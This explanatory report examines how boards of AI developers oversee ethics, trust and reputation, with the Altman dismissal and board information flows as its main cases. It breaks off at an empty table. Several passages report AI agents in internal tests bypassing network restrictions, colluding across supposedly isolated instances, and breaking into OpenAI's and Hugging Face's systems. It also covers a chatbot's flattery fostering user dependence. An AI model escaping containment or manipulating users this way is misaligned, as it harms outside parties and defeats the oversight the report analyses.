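# How corporate boards of AI companies oversee ethics, trustworthiness and reputational risk

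## What boards do, and what ethics, trustworthiness and reputational risk mean

A board of directors is legally in charge of a corporation. Its members appoint the chief executive, oversee the managers, and may have to answer in court for serious neglect of either task. At a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), about a dozen people are therefore formally responsible for how the company trains, tests and sells systems that hundreds of millions of others rely on. The leading American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, the parent of Google; Microsoft; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026.

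Legislators have passed rules for AI, notably the European Union's AI Act, but people inside the company decide whether a model needs another month of testing. Corporate law settles who may make such decisions but leaves their content almost entirely open. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation from Hamburg, acknowledges this but slightly overstates its case in arguing that corporate law already is AI law, on the grounds that training, testing, release and access are all corporate decisions.

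### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders supply a corporation's capital and receive shares, which normally carry a claim on profits and a vote. They use the vote, usually once a year, to elect directors. The directors choose the chief executive, set that person's pay and approve the largest decisions, such as a merger. The executives do nearly everything else, including hiring researchers, picking which models to train and setting release dates. A shareholder who dislikes a release date cannot overrule it, but can vote for different directors, who might then replace the chief executive. Each step takes time and a majority.

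These elections are usually uncontested. Meta's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) listed twelve candidates, all of them current directors nominated by the board. Shareholders may nominate rivals, but a rival campaign is expensive and few do. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a candidate to win a majority of the votes present, so shareholders can reject someone even with no rival on the ballot. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) listed ten candidates, including the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Chief executives often sit on the board that oversees them, with one vote among many.

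Some shares carry more votes than others. SpaceX offered the public shares with one vote each, while Musk holds most of a second class with ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A founder can win every election in such a dual-class company with a minority of the stock. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), whose members include large pension funds, objected in a letter to SpaceX because it believes a single class of voting shares is what keeps a board accountable to all shareholders.

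Whoever controls the votes can usually also remove directors between elections. This is the default under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic and most other large American corporations. Directors can act only as a group. A single director may ask questions, vote against a proposal or resign, but has no authority to give employees orders.

### Committees, independence and part-time directors

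A full board meets perhaps six or eight times a year, too rarely to check accounts or follow a safety programme in detail. Boards therefore hand parts of their work to committees, small groups of directors with a defined task and sometimes the power to decide on the board's behalf. Nearly every listed company has an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for executives' pay and a nominating committee that looks for new directors.

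Some companies follow this pattern for AI. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Microsoft has an internal council on responsible AI that meets quarterly and reports through the chief executive to the board's committee on environmental, social and public policy. The directors therefore receive the council's reports through the executive they oversee.

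Much of a committee's value depends on who sits on it. An independent director is one who is not an executive and has no tie that seems likely to compromise their judgment. The board usually decides whether a director meets that test. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. They required a majority of independent directors on the for-profit company's board but let that same board determine who qualified. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, objected in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI already counted as independent some directors with links to it through other organisations. The complaint is fair, though it applies to most large companies.

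The Nasdaq stock exchange requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX is one, as investingLive (2026) noted when the company filed for its listing in May 2026. Anthropic also described itself as one in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A controlled company can still choose to have mostly independent directors.

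Independence also explains why most directors are part-time. A full-time employee would draw a salary from the company and report to its chief executive, and so would find it hard to oversee that executive independently. Companies also want directors who know how to run a large organization, and these people usually have full-time jobs doing so. In July 2026, for example, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors for itself and the for-profit company: David Vélez, who founded and heads the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the financial company BNY.

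Directors' outside work can bring both expertise and conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Foundation said he would recuse himself from the Center's work on OpenAI matters and from all its model evaluations. Directors with jobs like these have little time for board work and depend heavily on what the company's managers choose to tell them.

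### The duties of care and loyalty

Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who looks after another's interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate as a reasonably careful person in their position would. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests before their own. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe loyalty to its mission. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose.

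Judges enforce these duties with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. It will not replace their judgment with its own merely because things went badly. If a board approves a ten-billion-dollar data centre after studying two independent forecasts of demand, and demand then collapses, shareholders who sue over the loss will almost certainly fail. They would have an argument about care if the directors had agreed to the project in a ten-minute phone call without any papers, or about loyalty if one of the directors had secretly owned the land.

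This gives the boards of AI companies wide freedom. The rule protects a board that holds back a profitable model because of poor safety test results, provided the directors can connect the delay to the company's long-run interest, and it equally protects a board that studies the same results in good faith and approves the release. Directors can face oversight liability if, in bad faith, they fail to set up or heed any system for monitoring serious risks. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes this duty as one that "requires attention without specifying conclusions". Since judges will rarely tell a board what to conclude, the decision depends heavily on which question the directors think they are answering.

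### Ethics, trustworthiness and reputational risk

Ethics concerns whether the company acts rightly towards those it affects, whether or not anyone finds out. Those affected include users, employees, people whose writing went into the training data, and bystanders who never chose to deal with the company.

Trustworthiness means that people have good reason to rely on the company's systems, promises and leaders. A model is trustworthy if it works as the company describes, within limits the company has disclosed. A promise is trustworthy if the company keeps it even when doing so hurts the business. A chief executive is trustworthy if they tell the board the whole truth, including the parts that reflect badly on management. Trustworthiness differs from trust, which people can misplace. For example, someone may well trust a chatbot that flatters them more than one that corrects them.

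Reputational risk is the chance that a company loses money, staff, customers or political support because others think worse of it. It depends on what people believe, so a company can suffer from a false accusation or prosper for years while its misconduct stays secret. It is the easiest of these subjects to raise with a board because its effects can be stated in money. In 2025, Meta warned investors that its AI projects might not succeed and that this "could adversely affect our business, reputation, or financial results". Such a warning is properly meant for investors, and it covers harm to others only as far as that harm affects Meta.

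OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in May 2024 shows how far the answers can differ. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that the model's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and readiness to agree with users fostered psychological dependence. They also allege that, to launch before a competitor, the company overrode its safety team's request for more time for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

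If the decision the parents describe came before a board in the week of the launch, directors who considered only reputation would probably go ahead. Launching first wins customers and good press, a delay looks like weakness, and any harm will come later, when perhaps nobody will connect it with the product. There is a strong ethical case for waiting, because the users most at risk are young or isolated people who are badly placed to judge the danger. There is also something to be said for launching, since many people benefit from getting a better assistant sooner. But the directors would have to weigh those benefits against harm to other people, and favourable headlines are irrelevant to that judgment.

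Trustworthiness depends on what the company has told people. If it has promised thorough testing, an early launch breaks that promise. If it had instead said plainly that testing was short and that the model tended to flatter, it would have been honest with its users. The ethical objection would still stand, because disclosing the risk in a technical document does not protect a vulnerable teenager who will never read it.

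By August 2025 the company faced a lawsuit and a great deal of bad publicity, which changed the reputational calculation. The ethical question had not changed since May 2024, when more testing might have supplied the facts to answer it.

### Who chooses the directors at six companies

The question a board puts first depends partly on who can dismiss the board, and the six companies differ greatly in who holds that power.

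| Company | Legal form, late 2026 | Who holds power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group) | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of seats; the co-founders' company for the rest |
| Alphabet | Listed corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have most of the votes |
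| Microsoft | Listed corporation | Shareholders at large; none has control |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed Texas corporation | Elon Musk, who has most of the votes |

Microsoft has the usual structure, with one class of voting shares spread among so many funds and individuals that no single holder can decide a vote. At Meta, Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes and about 14% of the economic interest, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. Page and Brin have 52% of the votes at Alphabet and less than 11% of the ownership, according to PRI's companion proposal, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Musk has held more than 82% of SpaceX's votes since it listed, according to The Standard's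 *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*.

The top two rows are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation the right to replace the for-profit company's directors at any time, and Not For Private Gain points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some of them. However, the Foundation is not very independent of the company. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the arrangement. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported a confidential filing in June for a stock market listing, with no date set.

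Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect most of the board. A company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on other shareholder business. People who buy the listed shares will therefore be able to vote but won't control either group of directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the table overstates the trust's power. The trustees and the founders have not yet had an open conflict that would test this.

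## The decisions a board controls and the limits of its power

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Nobody seriously disputed their right to dismiss him. Dismissal is the bluntest of a board's powers, and it is easier to understand alongside the others.

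### What directors can decide

Replacing the chief executive can change an AI developer's conduct more than anything else a board does. The chief executive picks the heads of research and safety, settles their disputes over computing time and decides how long testing lasts. In spring 2026 David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as an expert on nonprofits, for which Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, he told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. That principle is uncontroversial. A board can vote for dismissal in an afternoon, but the damage depends on who else leaves, which directors can't know beforehand. Threatening dismissal is less disruptive, but it works only while the chief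 executive believes the board could survive carrying out the threat.

Boards have milder options, such as appointing an independent chair, removing the chief executive from the board, or having the head of safety report to the board as well as to management. These steps take weeks and seldom provoke a walkout, but they leave the same chief executive in charge.

A board can also influence executives through their pay, though this works more slowly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests using performance share units, which typically turn into a varying number of shares after three years. A board could award more shares if the company met safety goals and avoided accidents. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that whoever measures it controls people's pay, and that someone whose shares arrive in three years won't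 worry about a danger that appears in ten.

The portion of pay that depends on safety may also be too small to deter a rushed launch. An executive who expects $20 million in shares, a tenth of it conditional on safety, could forfeit the whole safety portion and still collect $20.7 million if a rushed launch lifted the share price by 15%. OpenAI's board had little ability to influence Altman through share awards, since he told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company.

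Directors also approve the annual budget, which determines how many people test models and what share of computing power goes to safety research. These decisions take effect within months and involve a clear tradeoff, because a chip running safety experiments is not serving customers. But boards usually vote on totals and leave managers to divide them up, so a board that wants a particular safety team to last has to protect that team by name. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company dissolved her team and also its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

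Computing contracts bind a company for much longer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum is spread over years to come, but a company that owes anything close to it must sell a great deal of AI. Directors who want to be free to delay a model in 2028 should therefore discuss possible delays when the data-centre contract comes up for approval. If the board refuses the contract, the company may lose its place in the queue for chips, but once the company has signed, delaying a model also means finding another way to pay for the computing.

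Mergers, sales of the company and large issues of shares also need the board's approval. They take months to negotiate, are very hard to undo and determine whom the company will depend on. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Some colleagues of Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, later thought that Microsoft had obtained wider access to the technology than Altman had described to them. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as reported in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

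Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in two later deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it received. He was relying on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. A lawyer for Microsoft answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and Schizer replied that it could have had more. For oversight, dependence matters more than the price they disputed, because a nonprofit can get an excellent price and still depend too heavily on the buyer to oppose it.

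When a chief executive has an interest on both sides of a deal, directors can keep the executive out of the negotiation and commission their own valuation, though this adds a fee and some delay. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, in all of which Altman holds a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

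A board can influence more decisions by setting a company-wide policy than by ruling on a single deal. For example, it can require an internal panel to review every model before it goes on sale, though it then relies on managers to follow the rule. OpenAI had such a panel in 2023. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time, later testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel's review.

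Directors have more control when they reserve a decision for themselves, because managers who go ahead without a vote are then acting without authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds such a power and can stop a release. Before the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's board had also reserved the decision on when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Investors were not entitled to benefit from licences to AGI, so a vote declaring that the company had reached it could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, but the board never held one.

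It is hard to set the threshold for reserving decisions to the board. Directors who reserve every release will soon be approving them without reading the supporting material. If they reserve only releases that carry a grave risk, managers will decide which risks are grave, and the board may never vote.

### What directors cannot order

Very little of a model's behaviour comes from decisions that directors see. Many times a day, researchers choose training data, write practice tasks and decide which test results to worry about. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in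 July. A board that meets every six or eight weeks had no chance of stepping in sooner, but it could have paid for more auditors beforehand.

A board also cannot slow down other companies. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that a company pausing by itself could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. This is true within limits, but it is also convenient for a chief executive to believe. A board can delay one model for a month without the company losing its ability to compete.

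Directors can argue with employees, investors, suppliers and governments but can't give them instructions. Employees can resign, and California law voids most agreements that would keep them from joining a competitor. Investors can refuse to fund the next round. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Altman once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off the company's access to its servers. Governments also put pressure on AI companies. Microsoft gave up a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 because of competition authorities' concerns, and Amodei has written that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down.

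### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. In October 2025, he testified for Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and that a series of departures produced one. He took his concerns to Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the three directors who did not work for the company. When they asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

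These four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove both him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Sutskever told Altman on a video call. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Altman asked how he could help. The board said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees and describing "an evil coup". The other executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and could conceivably do so without the company, but it was a dreadful answer for hundreds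 of people whose jobs and savings were at stake. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about this and recalled the other directors being much more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

Murati was now working to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman a job and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after delivering the news of the dismissal.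 Meanwhile, outside investors were backing out of plans to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero.

On 21 November the board gave in, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman at the 2026 trial about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. If so, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, helped choose the directors who would oversee OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft.

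Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the outcome in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. Altman then rejoined the board alongside three new directors. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Outsiders could not judge it any better, because OpenAI had chosen what to publish.

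### What later testimony changed

For more than two years the public had little official explanation beyond the phrase about candour, until testimony at the trial added some detail. Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior", not a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). McCauley said the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them. Murati said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

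Murati's evidence is especially credible because she had led the effort to bring Altman back and had no obvious reason to vindicate the directors who dismissed him. Their charge that he was not consistently candid with the board looks stronger now than it did in November 2023.

The board's preparation looks worse. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to the executives whose experiences it described. It included a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who cited a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo listed several people the directors could interview, but Sutskever knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so.

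The board relied heavily on one executive, Murati, for its evidence and made her interim chief executive, but she then led the campaign against its decision. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026). Toner said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. Murati repeated her explanation in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

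On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The verdict leaves open whether Altman had been honest with his board and whether the board had been right to dismiss him, because the jury did not have to decide either question. Musk said he would appeal.

### Amoral drift and the power to leave

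The directors may have lost because formal power counts for little when staff and money can go elsewhere. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter generalizes this argument, starting from what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called amoral drift, the process by which a listed company loses its good intentions. A bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting more offers shareholders a high price. Each shareholder may prefer a clean company but owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to stay in control expect this and adopt the polluting policy themselves. Most of the remedies Hart and Zingales suggested move power from ordinary shareholders to a board, a foundation or a controlling owner, and OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted a version of this.

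The chapter argues that both companies were guarding against the wrong people. OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity and gave Microsoft a share of its profits in return for money and computing power. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning that they want profits as much as any shareholder does but can also cripple the company by withdrawing what it needs. By November 2023 OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to more than $80 billion. An employee with $1 million in shares at the old price stood to have about $2.8 million if things went well and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed.

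Much of the record fits the chapter's argument. No court overruled OpenAI's directors, and shareholders had no vote to remove them. The directors backed down because nine in ten employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The chapter adds that making OpenAI a public benefit corporation would probably not have helped, because that form changes what directors may consider but leaves staff and suppliers with the same leverage.

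The argument is weaker as an account of motive, though, and the chapter admits that it can only speculate about what happened. Sutskever said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he was not worried about losing his own equity. His word is not conclusive, because he still held a stake when he said so and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But the signatures don't reveal motive either, since employees could have signed to protect their work or their shares. "Drift" is also not quite the right word for a collapse that took one long weekend. The collapse shows how much the directors depended on other people, but it is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was gradually abandoning its purpose.

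The people involved had argued over much of this before the chapter appeared. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and called on governments to step in. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting the former directors' account and citing WilmerHale's finding that concerns about AI safety had not made Altman's removal necessary. That finding is a fair reply to the claim that the board was trying to stop a dangerous product, but it hardly addresses Toner and McCauley's argument about incentives.

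Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that a similar dismissal could not happen there, TIME reported. One reason was that even the directors elected by Anthropic's trust have duties to its stockholders, so they probably could not do anything as drastic. This reasoning concedes much of the amoral drift argument, because a board that would never attempt such a dismissal is no better protected against people with money at stake.

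The chapter's remedies are modest. Besides safety-linked pay, it discusses two kinds of debt that scholars have proposed: one that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and one that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash, which would give them less reason to push for profit. The chapter acknowledges that few investors would buy such debt on the scale that AI requires. It concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the matter to private arrangements.

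### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

The other explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement given how much they had at stake in the company. The directors chose an interim chief executive without making sure of her support, and they accused Altman of a lack of candour in a statement that gave no supporting evidence. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a board that would not explain itself, and most would have sided with Altman even if they had held no shares.

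A careful board would probably have suspended Altman first, or at least hired outside lawyers to interview the executives named in the memo. It would have secured Murati's agreement in writing, spoken to Microsoft and published a summary of its evidence along with the decision. These steps would have taken weeks, and the directors had some reason to think they did not have that long. Sutskever feared that Altman would shut the discussions down. The directors could also have lost their majority. Altman and Sutskever had talked that autumn about asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. If a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the four-to-two vote would have become a tie.

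The value of better preparation depends on how employees would have judged the evidence, some of which was serious. If Murati had said publicly in November 2023 what she later said under oath, and had stayed in the job, several hundred people might well have hesitated to sign the employee letter. But she believed the company could not survive without Altman, and Microsoft would have had the same reasons to want him back and the same control over the servers. A well-run dismissal would most likely have ended in a negotiated settlement, with Altman staying or returning under a stronger chair and the directors who challenged him keeping their seats. Bad preparation explains much of why those directors lost so quickly and completely, but it is much less clear that any amount of preparation would have let them run OpenAI without him.

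## How directors find out what is happening inside the company

OpenAI's directors based their case against Altman in 2023 largely on screenshots from one executive, and most of the people who could have confirmed or corrected that evidence worked for Altman. Part-time directors usually face a similar problem, because they depend on what managers show them and what they learn through other channels.

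### From an engineer to the board

Team leads making quick judgements under deadline probably filter out more than all the later reporting steps combined, and nobody higher up can review a report that a lead never wrote. For example, an engineer might tell her team lead that a model under test has opened a website it should have been unable to reach. The lead has to decide whether this is a faulty setting, which the team can fix quickly, or evidence about the model's behaviour that other people need. Most odd results are faulty settings, so a lead who fixes the problem and moves on is usually right.

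A concern that hasn't been dropped goes to an internal safety group. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities in its models, the group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees those decisions. A group like this works from a summary of what the engineer saw. It may ask for another round of tests, which can take weeks, and some of its members may run departments whose launch dates depend on the outcome.

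Executives then decide what to tell the directors, and they can mislead without lying. They might accurately report "containment problem found and fixed" but leave out that the problem lasted a month and had happened twice before. They can also wait to report a problem until they understand what went wrong. Waiting is reasonable, since directors don't want to hear about a half-investigated problem every week, but it also lets executives put off the discussion until after a launch.

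A board committee normally works from an agenda and papers that managers prepare, though it can ask for more. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), SSC chair Zico Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had many times requested more data before a final review and that this had delayed models. But directors can ask only about problems they know of or suspect, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The full board usually hears about the committee's work from its chair, perhaps for ten minutes in a meeting with a crowded agenda.

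The delays add up even when everybody behaves well. If the lead waits a week for the next team meeting, the safety group takes two weeks, the executives take another week and the committee next meets a month later, directors hear about the website eight weeks after the engineer saw it. A board can shorten this by deciding beforehand which incidents must be reported to directors. For example, it could require that the committee's chair hear within two days about any model that gets onto the internet without permission, whatever the team lead thinks. Rules like this also produce many false alarms.

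### Three lines of defence and the routes around management

Banks and insurers have long organised these checks as "three lines of defence", a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors has promoted since 2013. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks. At an AI company, they are the teams that train, test and sell models. The second line is the specialists who set limits and monitor the first, such as security staff, compliance lawyers and a safety group. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the directors.

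The first and second lines both answer to the chief executive, so a board that hears only from them gets only management's account. The lines can also overlap. Safety researchers at AI companies often build a model's safeguards and then judge whether those safeguards are good enough, which puts them in two lines at once. Having three lines can make people in each one a little less careful, because they can assume that another line will catch mistakes.

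The independence of internal auditors depends mainly on who hires their head, sets that person's pay and approves the list of audits for the year. If the board's audit committee does all this, a chief executive can't quietly drop an awkward audit. An auditor might pull twenty security alerts from the past quarter and find out who heard about each one and what they did. But auditors usually plan their work months ahead, which makes them slow to examine new problems, and few of them know much about training models. They also show drafts to the managers concerned, whose comments tend to make the wording milder. At OpenAI, the Attorney General agreements require an audit and risk committee on the board of the for-profit company, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so someone has to make sure that an auditor's safety findings reach both committees.

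A chief risk officer can bring concerns to directors faster. Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large American bank to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive, so the officer can routinely take disagreements to the directors. But the officer works with the chief executive every day and sees the committee only a few times a year. A board can partly offset this by meeting the officer without other executives present and requiring the committee's consent before anyone can dismiss the officer.

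Whistleblower lines let an employee bypass every level of management. The audit committee of a company listed in the United States must have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting, but this requirement doesn't cover complaints about unsafe models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous internal channel, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That is valuable, though a quarter is a long time in AI development. Anonymity is also weak in a specialised team. If only six people saw a test result, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it knows it probably came from one of them, and legal protection against retaliation helps only after the retaliation has happened.

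Outside evaluators have no career at the company to protect, so they are the most independent source of information a board can get. But the company controls their access and usually decides what they examine.

### What OpenAI's former directors were not told

Tasha McCauley, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2018, said in testimony for Musk's trial that its structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. She described "repeated crisis events" arising from Altman's behaviour and said the directors were hearing that other people in the company had begun to copy the dishonesty she attributed to him. If so, the board would also have had trouble relying on the people below Altman, as a board must when it distrusts its chief executive.

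Helen Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI's board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman replied soon afterwards that he disagreed with her recollection. A fairly innocent explanation is that managers may not have thought the launch worth a board paper, because OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview. But it became the most important product the company had launched, so managers are unreliable judges of what the board needs to know even when they have nothing to hide.

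Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. OpenAI had announced the model eleven days before it dismissed Altman. The main evidence was testimony from Murati, an executive who was never a director, that Altman had misled her about whether a new model could skip the internal panel's review. Schizer told the jury that if Musk's lawyers proved such conduct, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. Altman's general answer at the trial was that he had not tried to deceive the board.

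If Murati's account is true, the failure happened two levels below the directors. The panel could not report a problem with a model it had not reviewed, and because the directors weren't expecting a report, they had no way to notice that one was missing.

In a separate incident about a year earlier, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in *The Wall Street Journal*. The independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test. This is alarming even if nobody lied, because the directors learned of a skipped safety review only by chance. A standing rule that every skipped review must be reported to a named director would have been much more reliable.

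### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

OpenAI had a new board, a safety committee and a written framework by the summer of 2026, when its AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August gives unusually precise dates for what its staff saw.

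| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
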